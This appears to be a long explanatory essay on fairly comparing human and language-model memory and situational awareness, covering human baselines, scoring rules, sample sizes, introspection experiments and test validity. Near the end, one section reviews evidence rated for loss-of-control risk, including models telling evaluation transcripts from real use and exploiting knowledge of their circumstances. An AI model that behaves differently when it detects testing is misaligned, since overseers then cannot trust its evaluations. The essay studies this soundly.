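Dividing by the length of the scale makes tasks with different maximum scores comparable. A likeness of 1 means that the two sets of scores have exactly the same distribution. The general formula, which also works for groups of different sizes, is

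W = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

where F(t) is the share of people who score t or less and G(t) is the same share for the model's runs. If you draw F and G as two curves, W is the area between them.

The published likeness for digit span is 0.324, which is close to the example but doesn't quite fit the published human average. If every run of a model reaches 20 and people average 6.88, the likeness should be 0.344. A likeness of 0.324 would correspond to a human average of about 6.5. Ten of the 50 people did not complete all the tasks, and counting three missing results as zeros would produce almost exactly this difference. Whatever the cause, the error is far too small to change the finding that models remember many more digits than people.

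### Making a model forget

Wang and colleagues tried to make models' memory more human by telling them to simulate a person in a psychology experiment and describing the conditions, such as having three minutes to read a passage. In a stronger version, they added that humans have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes. Averaged over the ten tasks, GPT-5.4's likeness to people was 0.626 with the plain instructions, 0.624 with the first prompt and 0.638 with the stronger one. Claude Opus 4.6's score also barely changed.

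Some models did respond to the reminder, but not reliably. It brought Qwen3-30B-Thinking's digit span down from 20 to 4.34, well below the human average. Showing GPT-5.4 the complete results of five people on the same task helped more. But results from word recognition did not help it imitate people on digit span, or vice versa, so it seems to have copied the mistakes in the examples without learning how much people remember in general.

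With the four-note memory, the model reads the material, writes up to four labelled notes, and then answers from the notes alone. The limit is in line with an estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in working memory. This method raised GPT-5.4's average likeness to 0.743. It raised Qwen3-8B's from 0.602 to 0.865 in the mode where the model reasons before answering.

Opus 4.6 reached only 0.672 but could still repeat 20 digits. The software limits how many notes a model can keep but not how long they are. The instructions asked for chunks of one to three items, which would allow 12 digits at most, so Opus 4.6 must have put more than three digits in some notes. A person can't decide to exceed her memory span in this way.

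Likeness can also rise when a model gets worse at the task, because the measure treats remembering too little and remembering too much alike. With four notes, Llama 3.3 70B could not reverse the shortest list, and its average fell from 19.36 to zero. Its likeness rose from 0.31 to 0.73 because zero is closer than 19 to what people manage. Someone who read only the likeness would wrongly conclude that the model had become much more human.

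Comparing fifty runs of a model to fifty people is also difficult because the people differ in ability, whereas the runs are more like one person taking the test fifty times. With four notes, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode averaged 7.00 digits and had a likeness of 0.93. That matches a typical person well, but it doesn't represent people who remember five digits or nine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design their method to reproduce differences between people, and suggest giving the model a different persona on each run.

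### Forgetting the same things

Even when the models' scores came closer to people's, their mistakes often still differed from people's. When people got a list of digits wrong, 55% of their answers still had the right number of digits. For models that had the reminder about human memory, 87% of wrong answers had the right number, because these models tended to repeat the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models with four notes often gave the beginning of the list and stopped.

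Wang and colleagues also looked at whether errors came in runs. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time. The rate was 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with four notes. People seem to forget several digits in a row, but they often recover and get later ones right.

A human and a model can get equal scores despite a complete mismatch of this kind. Suppose a reader and a model each answer eight questions about a short story in which a pipe bursts.

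| Question | Reader | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What burst? | right | right |
| Whom did the owner shout at? | right | wrong |
| What did the dog do? | right | wrong |
| What fell on the sofa? | right | wrong |
| How much was the bill? | wrong | right |
| How wide was the pipe? | wrong | right |
| What colour was the van? | wrong | right |
| What was the neighbour's name? | wrong | wrong |

The reader and the model each score four out of eight. If fifty readers and fifty model runs all answered this way, the distance between the two sets of scores would be zero and the likeness would be a perfect 1, even though the readers remembered the dramatic events and the model remembered the paperwork.

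A measure called Cohen's kappa picks up the difference. It compares how often two test-takers agree, counting both right and both wrong as agreement, with how often they would agree by chance. Here they agree on two questions out of eight, or 0.25. Since each is right half the time, chance alone would make them agree on half:

Kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.25 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = −0.5

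A kappa of 1 means that the model and the reader get the same questions right, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. If the model answered everything correctly, kappa would be 0 whichever questions the reader missed, because the model would have no errors to compare with the reader's. The near-perfect models would therefore need a harder test before anyone could tell whether they miss the same questions as people.

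People don't all make the same mistakes either. A reader who owns a dog may remember the dog in a story but forget the sofa. We should therefore compare how well a model agrees with people to how well people agree with one another, as *CogGym* did for commonsense reasoning.

Psychologists already know something about the pattern of human recall for stories. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* reports online experiments in which many people read stories of different lengths. The researchers represented the meaning of each clause, and of the whole story, as a list of numbers. The closer a clause was in meaning to the whole story, the more likely people were to recall it. As stories got longer, people increasingly summarised them and left out precise details. A model that scored like people but recalled minor details as often as central ones would not match this pattern.

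The same researchers had people read scrambled versions of some stories, which Pink and colleagues could not do with a whole novel. Recall got significantly worse, but people could still recognise what they had read almost as well. They tended to recall events in the original story's order rather than the order they had read them in. This suggests that people rebuild a story from its plot, while the two Llama models judged the order of passages about as well without a plot. The evidence is indirect because people in this study retold a story rather than choosing which of two passages came first.

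Wang and colleagues tried a practical use for human-like forgetting. They wrote ten invented biographies in four versions each, for example with the important facts repeated or with irrelevant details added. A hundred people each read one version and answered ten questions from memory. The models took the same test, and the researchers compared pairs of versions to check whether the one a model remembered better was also the one people remembered better. Llama 3 8B with four notes did best, agreeing with people on about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. There is room for improvement, but the human results were also noisy. Each of the 40 texts had only two or three readers, so some pairs probably came out in the wrong order by chance, and even a perfect imitation of human memory would have missed those.

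### Fair conditions for different minds

A wrong answer may mean that a system lacks an ability, or only that the test kept it from showing that ability, as probably happened when Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored zero. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) calls what a system knows its competence and what it does on a test its performance. Developmental psychologists rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall and merely lack the motor control to hold on to them.

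Firestone offers three ways to keep such obstacles from deciding a comparison. His examples come from machine vision.

*The machine should have the same limits as people.* Faint noise on a picture of a cat can make a vision model call it a dog, although people see no change. Researchers looked for noise that would still fool models viewing the picture through a simulated human retina. That noise added doglike features that people could see, and after a brief glimpse they also mistook the cat for a dog. A difference in eyesight therefore explained part of the apparent difference in thinking.

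People should be tested under the same constraints as the model. One model labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes a crossword puzzle, which makes more sense given that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from similar options agreed with the model more often than chance.

*People and models should each get a task that suits them.* People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Models' accuracy collapsed in the same way when researchers chose patches to suit the models. It had seemed to decline gradually in an earlier study, which used patches chosen to suit people.

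Any difference that remains after all this is more likely to be deep. For example, researchers raised a chimpanzee with sign language so that its vocal tract would not hold it back, but it never learned to sign in grammatical sentences.

All three remedies have counterparts in memory tests. The four-note memory limits the machine. Letting people reread the passage limits them less and matches the model's conditions. Asking an assistant about its own sessions and a person about her own week gives each a suitable task. This last remedy is in tension with the usual advice. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022), for example, emphasises rigorous comparisons on the same task. An identical task is easier to score and defend, but a test of memory for one's own past can't be identical for a person and an assistant because their pasts differ.

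The four-note memory also differs from the simulated retina in that it restricts memory itself, which is what we are testing. The retina changed only what reached the model, and the human-like errors that followed were a discovery. If a model with four notes scores like people, we learn that this limit is enough to produce such scores, but not that the model's own memory works like ours.

### Choosing and testing the people

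Researchers usually scrutinise the model's side of a comparison much more closely than the human side, as *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* complains. It warns against what Buckner called anthropofabulation, judging other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. *AwarenessBench* took this risk on two functions by giving people a score of 100 without testing them.

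*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, includes a useful checklist for human baselines. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report the participants' scores, the testing conditions, the resources people could use, and any differences from the test the model took. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, which is the right approach for questions with no human counterpart.

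Wang and colleagues report most of this, so their study shows well how much a human score depends on ordinary decisions.

They recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and accepted only native English speakers in the United States who had completed at least 100 earlier studies with high approval ratings. Such people are practised at following instructions on a screen, so they are a sensible choice for a memory experiment. But neither they nor the readers from Goodreads are the representative sample of educated adults that DeepMind's protocol calls for.

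Study time may matter as much as who takes part. Participants had three minutes to read a passage of about 600 words, or 200 words a minute, which leaves most adults little time to reread. They had one minute to learn each map. With ten minutes, they would surely have averaged more than 10.98 out of 15. Because the human score depends on study time, it would be more informative to measure it at several times, such as one, three and ten minutes, and report which one the model's score matches.

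A delay before the questions lowers people's scores, but not those of a model that still has the passage in its context window. In this study, the questions followed as soon as the text disappeared. After a week, people would have forgotten much more, so a researcher could make almost any model look superior to them by waiting longer. The delay should be one that matters in practice, and the text should leave the model's context window when people can no longer see it.

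Someone taking a test at home can also write down the digits. Wang and colleagues describe no check for this, but their average span of 6.88 suggests that not many people did it. That average is close to the seven or so digits that psychologists have found for decades, and it would have been much higher if many people had taken notes. The map and the crafting recipes have no established average to compare against, and a quick sketch would be just as easy and helpful there.

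*Pay and fatigue.* Participants received a flat $20 for a session of up to an hour. Several tasks ended after a set number of mistakes, so a bored participant could finish sooner for the same pay by making mistakes. A bonus for accuracy, like the one Epoch paid its board-game players, would remove that incentive. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks so that fatigue wouldn't affect some tasks more than others, but fatigue still lowers people's scores overall and doesn't affect models.

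The instructions also differed in small ways. People knew in advance that the passage would disappear, while models given the plain instructions were told only to read it and then answer. On N-back, people had a practice round with feedback, and the models got a written example. In story recall, everyone was supposed to keep to the original wording, but the main score measured closeness in meaning. A person who struggled to reconstruct exact sentences would have scored higher by writing down the gist of more of the story.

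The finding that models can repeat far more digits than people still holds, because no reasonable change in pay or study time would bring people from 7 digits to 20. Pay and study time matter much more when the scores are close. On the story questions, people averaged 7.96 and GPT-5.4 with four notes averaged 8.58, and an extra minute of reading might close that gap.

### How many people are enough?

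Testing fifty people gives a fairly precise average. If their digit spans have a standard deviation of two digits, the standard error of the average is 2 ÷ √50, or about 0.3 digits.

Percentiles need far more people. Suppose a system does better than exactly half of the population. In a sample of 50, the share of people that it beats will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentile points

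The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the study could place this average system anywhere from the 36th percentile to the 64th. With 12 people, the size of each group that took *AwarenessBench*, the standard error is 14 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 625 people.

A claim about the 99th percentile, the threshold that Burnell and colleagues prefer for outstanding performance, is out of reach for a sample of 50. Only one person in a hundred scores above that level, so most samples of 50 won't include anyone who does. Suppose the system beats all 50. A system at the 95th percentile would also do that fairly often:

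0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about one time in 13

To show with the usual 95% confidence that a system is at or above the 99th percentile, researchers would need to test 299 people and find that the system beat all of them, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If even one person did better, the researchers would need a larger sample.

Running the model more often doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because the uncertainty comes from the number of people. Asking everyone more questions makes each person's score more reliable, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because the sample still contains only 50 people. A larger sample also doesn't correct for choosing the wrong people. Testing five thousand experienced Prolific users would show very precisely where a system ranks among experienced Prolific users, but not necessarily where it ranks among people in general.

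### One success or success every time

People usually answer each test question once, but a model can answer it any number of times, so researchers have to decide whether one correct answer is enough.

Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models under a lenient rule and a strict rule on Humanity's First Exam, whose elementary questions come in 136 groups of four related versions. A model gets credit under the lenient rule if it succeeds at least once in four attempts, and under the strict rule only if it repeatedly gets all four versions right. The five best models all scored 100% under the lenient rule, but between 80.5% and 92.4% under the strict one. The difference was much greater for weaker models. Among 12 selected models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, lenient scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, and strict scores from 18.6% to 92.4%.

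The choice of rule could even decide whether a person or a model comes out ahead. Suppose a woman answers 98% of such questions correctly and makes her few mistakes at random, through lapses of attention. On single attempts, she does as well as the best models. If the strict rule asks for four correct answers to each of four versions, she needs 16 in a row:

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

She would now score 72%, well below the five best models' average of 85.8%. But if all her mistakes came from a few groups of questions that she always gets wrong, she would still score about 98% and beat every model. Her single-attempt score is the same in both cases, so we can't use a human baseline with one attempt per question to determine which case describes people.

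Using the groups of related versions is better than asking people the same question several times, because people would remember their earlier answers, while a model starts afresh on each attempt. A researcher could give people one version from each group per week for four weeks, count the groups in which they answered every version correctly, and apply the same rule to the models.

However, it would be unfair to use these questions to place models among people. Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that people could easily solve without specialist knowledge and that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. This is a good way to find models' weaknesses, but it selects questions on which people have the advantage. The weaknesses are also mostly visual. Perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Rojas reports that the most common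 were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects.

A test of episodic memory could use the same design without those questions. On four different days, a tester could ask Marta's assistant which worktop she rejected, what she disliked about the oak, what she chose instead and which decision came first. The tester would ask her architect the same four questions on the same days. An assistant that finds the right note on three of the four days would get full marks under the lenient rule and none under the strict one. Marta would care about the strict rule because she has to order the worktop.

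## Whether a score shows the capacity

Suppose Marta's assistant and her architect take a memory test about the renovation under fair conditions, and each gets 65% of the questions right. To conclude that the assistant remembers events as the architect does, we need five premises:

1. Nobody can answer the questions without the capacity.
2. The model did not learn the answers in training.
3. A wrong answer shows a lack of the capacity.
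4. The questions cover the whole capacity.
5. The result holds outside the test.

If an architect and an AI assistant both score 65%, they both get 35% of the answers wrong, but possibly for different reasons. The architect may have forgotten the details, while the assistant may have had them in its log but searched for the wrong word.

### Working out the order from the plot

A reader can put some passages in order from the plot alone. Suppose the plot settles the order of 30% of the pairs in a test, and she guesses the rest:

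0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65

The Goodreads members who had read the Christie novel scored 64% on passages of 50 words, so their score alone doesn't show that they remembered when they had read any of the passages. A model can reach 57%, the highest score any model got without the book, by finding useful clues in only 14% of pairs and guessing on the rest. But testing models without the book measures only how much the clues in the passages help, and someone who knows the story can use their knowledge of the plot too.

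Shuffling the novel removes the plot, but it is impractical with human readers. A more practical control would be to give a second group a two-page summary instead of the novel and ask them to order the same passages. Their score would roughly measure how much knowing the plot helps. The novel readers' advantage over this group would be better evidence of memory for the reading itself, though some of it would come from plot details the summary left out.

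### Reciting a description of oneself

An assistant that correctly calls itself a language model may be repeating something from its training. Developers train assistants on examples of how to describe themselves, and the same training could make a model with a completely different design give the same description, which would then be wrong. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), most research on what models know about themselves concerns factual self-knowledge, the kind a model can learn this way.

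Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for saying that a model is reporting on its own internal state:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
3. The influence is internal, which means that the model didn't work out its state by reading what it had already written.
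4. The model represents the fact that it is in this state before or while reporting it, and doesn't simply turn an impulse to say "love" into the word "love".

A recited description can meet the first condition and fail the second. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested the second by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too. He recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt written in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a control prompt, and added the difference to its activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered that it did and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injection.

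Even with the best settings, the two strongest models Lindsey tested did this only about 20% of the time. He also warns that they may have made up the rest of what they said about the experience. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar control, keeping the visible text the same while changing the model's hidden state and varying where the change is made. If the model's report follows the change, it can't have come from the text.

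It is unclear whether models know anything about themselves that an observer couldn't learn from their behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that the similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-reports in such a test.

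Situational awareness doesn't require this kind of introspection, however. A hospital patient can learn where she is by reading her wristband. Similarly, an assistant is aware of its circumstances if it sees a log in its list of tools and concludes that it can save Marta's decision there. Its answer depends on its situation, even though it doesn't meet the condition that the influence be internal.

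A tester can check for that dependence by changing the facts between runs. Suppose she tosses a coin for each of four features: whether the assistant has a log, whether it can search the web, whether it can see images, and whether its context window is large or small. The assistant can discover each one from its instructions or by trying it. An assistant that recites a stock description will get all four right in only one run out of 16 on average:

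0.5⁴ = 0.0625

The tester should also change the wording of the conversation while keeping the facts the same. *Don't Ask* cites research in which models' self-reports changed with the framing even though the state of the task did not.

The table summarises the main controls against shortcuts and learned answers.

| Control | What it excludes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented material | Knowledge of the original text | The model guesses from what usually happens in stories |
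| Private questions | Training on the test itself | The model has trained on very similar questions |
| Shuffling | Working out the order from the plot | People may not be able to take the same test |
| Facts that change between runs | Reciting a fixed description | The prompt states the fact, so the model only has to repeat it |

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends private questions, checks for contamination, and new tasks generated by a program. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data.

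### When the model has the answer and can't find it

If the assistant can't say which worktop Marta rejected, it may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion separated these failures for facts in a model's weights. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

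To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it continue the text or answer a question in that context. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

They then asked four questions without the passage. Two gave the band and asked for the club, and two did the reverse. A fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four. Models answered these questions both with and without extra reasoning beforehand.

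The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without extra reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In models designed to reason before answering, the extra reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had apparently not encoded. Because none of the questions needed several steps of deduction, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

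Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded, but four out of four to count as known. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing every question, whether or not it sees the passage, and that this chance is 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones. If its successes are independent, the results would be:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
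|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each question | 96% | 89% |
| Encoded: at least one of two | 1 − 0.04² = 99.8% | 1 − 0.11² = 98.8% |
| Known: all four | 0.96⁴ = 84.9% | 0.89⁴ = 62.7% |

Rare facts would then seem to be stored almost as well as popular ones but much harder to recall, even though seeing the passage made no difference. The real figures for Gemini 3 Pro look quite similar. It had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Its successes on the four questions were surely not independent, so the definitions probably explain less of the gap than this example suggests.

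The results for reversed questions are harder to dismiss. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts when the question followed the order in the source, and only 74% when it reversed that order. Nearly all the models showed this difference. But when the models chose from four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13, and were easier for nine. A model that can pick Oasis out of four bands but can't produce the name without the options has some record of the link between the band and the club.

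People have similar failures. A word can be on the tip of your tongue, and thinking of related things or of where you heard it often brings it back. People can also predict that they would recognise an answer they can't recall. In such cases, their performance on an open question understates what they know. Firestone describes this as the difference between performance and competence. Calderon and colleagues point out these parallels but don't claim that models and people remember in the same way.

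The parallel is incomplete because both human experiences include a judgment about one's own memory. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue knows it is worth trying longer to recall it. The study measured whether models recalled and recognised answers, but not whether they could tell which missing answers they were likely to find.

The facts in this study belong to semantic memory, so its percentages don't apply to memory for events, but its method does. A tester could ask the architect and the assistant an open question about what Marta rejected, then add a cue, such as that it happened on the day the tiles arrived, and finally offer four answers to choose from. Suppose both score 60% on the open questions, and the cue raises the architect's score to 85% but leaves the assistant's at 60%. The architect had many of the memories but couldn't retrieve them without the cue. The assistant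 either lacked the records or couldn't use the cue, and the tester can find out which by reading its log.

A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with memory or awareness. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks require a specific output format, which can be difficult for a model. They recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

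### What the questions cover

Whether a test covers enough depends on what its users want to claim, and a claim that goes further beyond the test needs more evidence. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which one can't. In their example, a system's high score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fairly good evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

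Their framework has five forms of validity. The last column of the table applies them to a test of memory for the order of passages in a novel.

| Form | Question | Applied to memory for order |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover everything relevant? | Does the test include what happened and where, or only the order? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an accepted standard or predict an outcome? | Do they predict how often an assistant confuses an old decision with a new one? |
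| Construct | Do the scores reflect the capacity and nothing else? | Do they rise with scores on other memory tests, and not just with reading skill? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Is it the same for a month of conversations as for a novel? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Do developers improve memory for order and neglect the rest? |

Construct validity has three parts. Structural validity means the test reflects how the parts of the capacity fit together. Convergent validity means its scores agree with other measures of the same capacity, and discriminant validity means they can be told apart from measures of something else. The measures of evaluation awareness that Nayan and colleagues compared had poor convergent validity.

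The order task has limited content validity as a test of episodic memory, but it is a much better test of the narrower claim that a system remembers order. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

It is often unclear which inference a benchmark supports. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522 = 0.408). About half (53.4%) had evidence of construct validity, 32.4% had a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% had statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing results.

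A test can be sound even when the definition of the capacity it measures is contested. Psychologists still disagree about whether episodic memory requires conscious recollection, and no test designer can settle that before writing questions. Bean and colleagues recommend stating which definition a test uses and what it leaves out, and measuring each part of the capacity separately. An episodic memory test that did this could leave out conscious recollection and still support a clear claim about memory for what happened, where and when.

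### Nineteen studies, rated for validity

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to judge the evidence on situational awareness. It rates 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to people losing control of AI agents. One of the eight is situational awareness in the AI-safety sense.

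Three authors rated each study separately for construct, content and external validity, using Salaudeen's framework. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority normally decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, the property was labelled plausible or implausible depending on what the study had found, "highly" if two or more ratings were "reasonable" and "weakly" if fewer were. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

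No study earned a "reasonable" rating for external validity, so none of this evidence strongly supports the premise that results hold outside the test. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions. Researchers who test ordinary memory have less of an excuse, because they can safely watch an assistant help with a real kitchen for a month.

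The overall verdict on situational awareness was "weakly implausible", and it was the only one of the eight properties that the evidence leaned against. Six studies addressed it. Three found signs of situational awareness, but one of those was speculative, which is why the executive summary mentions two positive studies and the section on situational awareness mentions three. The speculative study, by Needham and colleagues, examined whether models can tell tests from real use. All three raters judged its construct validity "insufficient", and the paper raises the concern that models may have recognised public benchmark questions from their training.

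Of the three studies offered as evidence that models lack the capacity, the strongest tested leading models in a controlled setting and found that they failed its situational awareness tasks. The other two are weaker evidence. One introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, whose scores correlated moderately with scores on a general knowledge exam. The correlation is a reason to doubt that a high score shows situational awareness, but it doesn't show that models are unaware of their circumstances.

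The other is the experiment by Binder and colleagues, which Uuk and colleagues count as evidence against situational awareness because the models' ability did not generalise robustly. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents the same experiment as evidence that a model has access to internal information about itself. Both readings are defensible, since a model could have such access on simple tasks and lose it on harder ones. If we set aside these two studies, three remain that support the property and one that counts against it.

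The verdict also depended on how strictly the raters scored. It became "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. No other property's verdict changed direction. Stricter scoring probably made the verdict more confident because a strict rater would find the weak positive studies insufficient. Under the rules, nothing substantial would then offset the one study rated "highly implausible".

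Even that rating depended on how the votes were combined. The study received two "reasonable" ratings overall because the majority decided each form of validity separately. Only one of the three raters gave it two "reasonable" ratings. The other two gave it one each, and either rater's judgments alone would have made its evidence weakly implausible.

The raters agreed unanimously on 60% of their 75 judgments, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24. Kappa was low partly because most ratings were "proceed with caution", so the raters would often have agreed by chance. A measure less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.67.

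The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out later results such as Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 at telling test transcripts from real ones. Its verdict is most useful as a judgment of the tests available then, and provides little evidence about the situational awareness of models in late 2026.

### Useful for prediction

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that a systematic lack of construct validity makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test can be useful without measuring its construct well. For example, if Olympiad scores reliably predict who will do well in college linear algebra, they are valid for that purpose, even if people disagree about whether they measure mathematical reasoning.

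The same reply could apply to Marta's case. Suppose a company gives the order task to 30 assistants, then uses them on real renovations and finds that those with higher scores forget fewer of their clients' decisions. Marta could then reasonably use the scores to choose an assistant without knowing whether any of the assistants has episodic memory.

But the company needs to have checked the scores against real renovations. A plausible explanation of why the order task should predict forgotten decisions is not enough. The new assistant also has to resemble the 30 in the study. If its developer has trained it on passage ordering, or if it keeps its records very differently, the relationship found there may not hold. The setting matters too. *Don't Ask* cites research in which models' self-reports predicted their behaviour or not, depending on whether researchers collected both in the same context.

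Predictions are also hard to check when the outcome is rare or dangerous. A company can count forgotten worktops, but a developer can't wait for a model to exploit knowledge of its own circumstances to find out whether a situational awareness test predicted that behavior. The developer then has to rely on an argument about what the test measures, so the dispute over the construct matters again.

To compare a model with a person, the same score must also predict the same outcome for both. Suppose assistants that score 65% on the order task forget eight of every hundred decisions, while architects with the same score forget three, because they notice when they are unsure and phone the client. The test would predict well within each group, but a client whose assistant matched her architect at 65% would be wrong to expect them to forget equally often.
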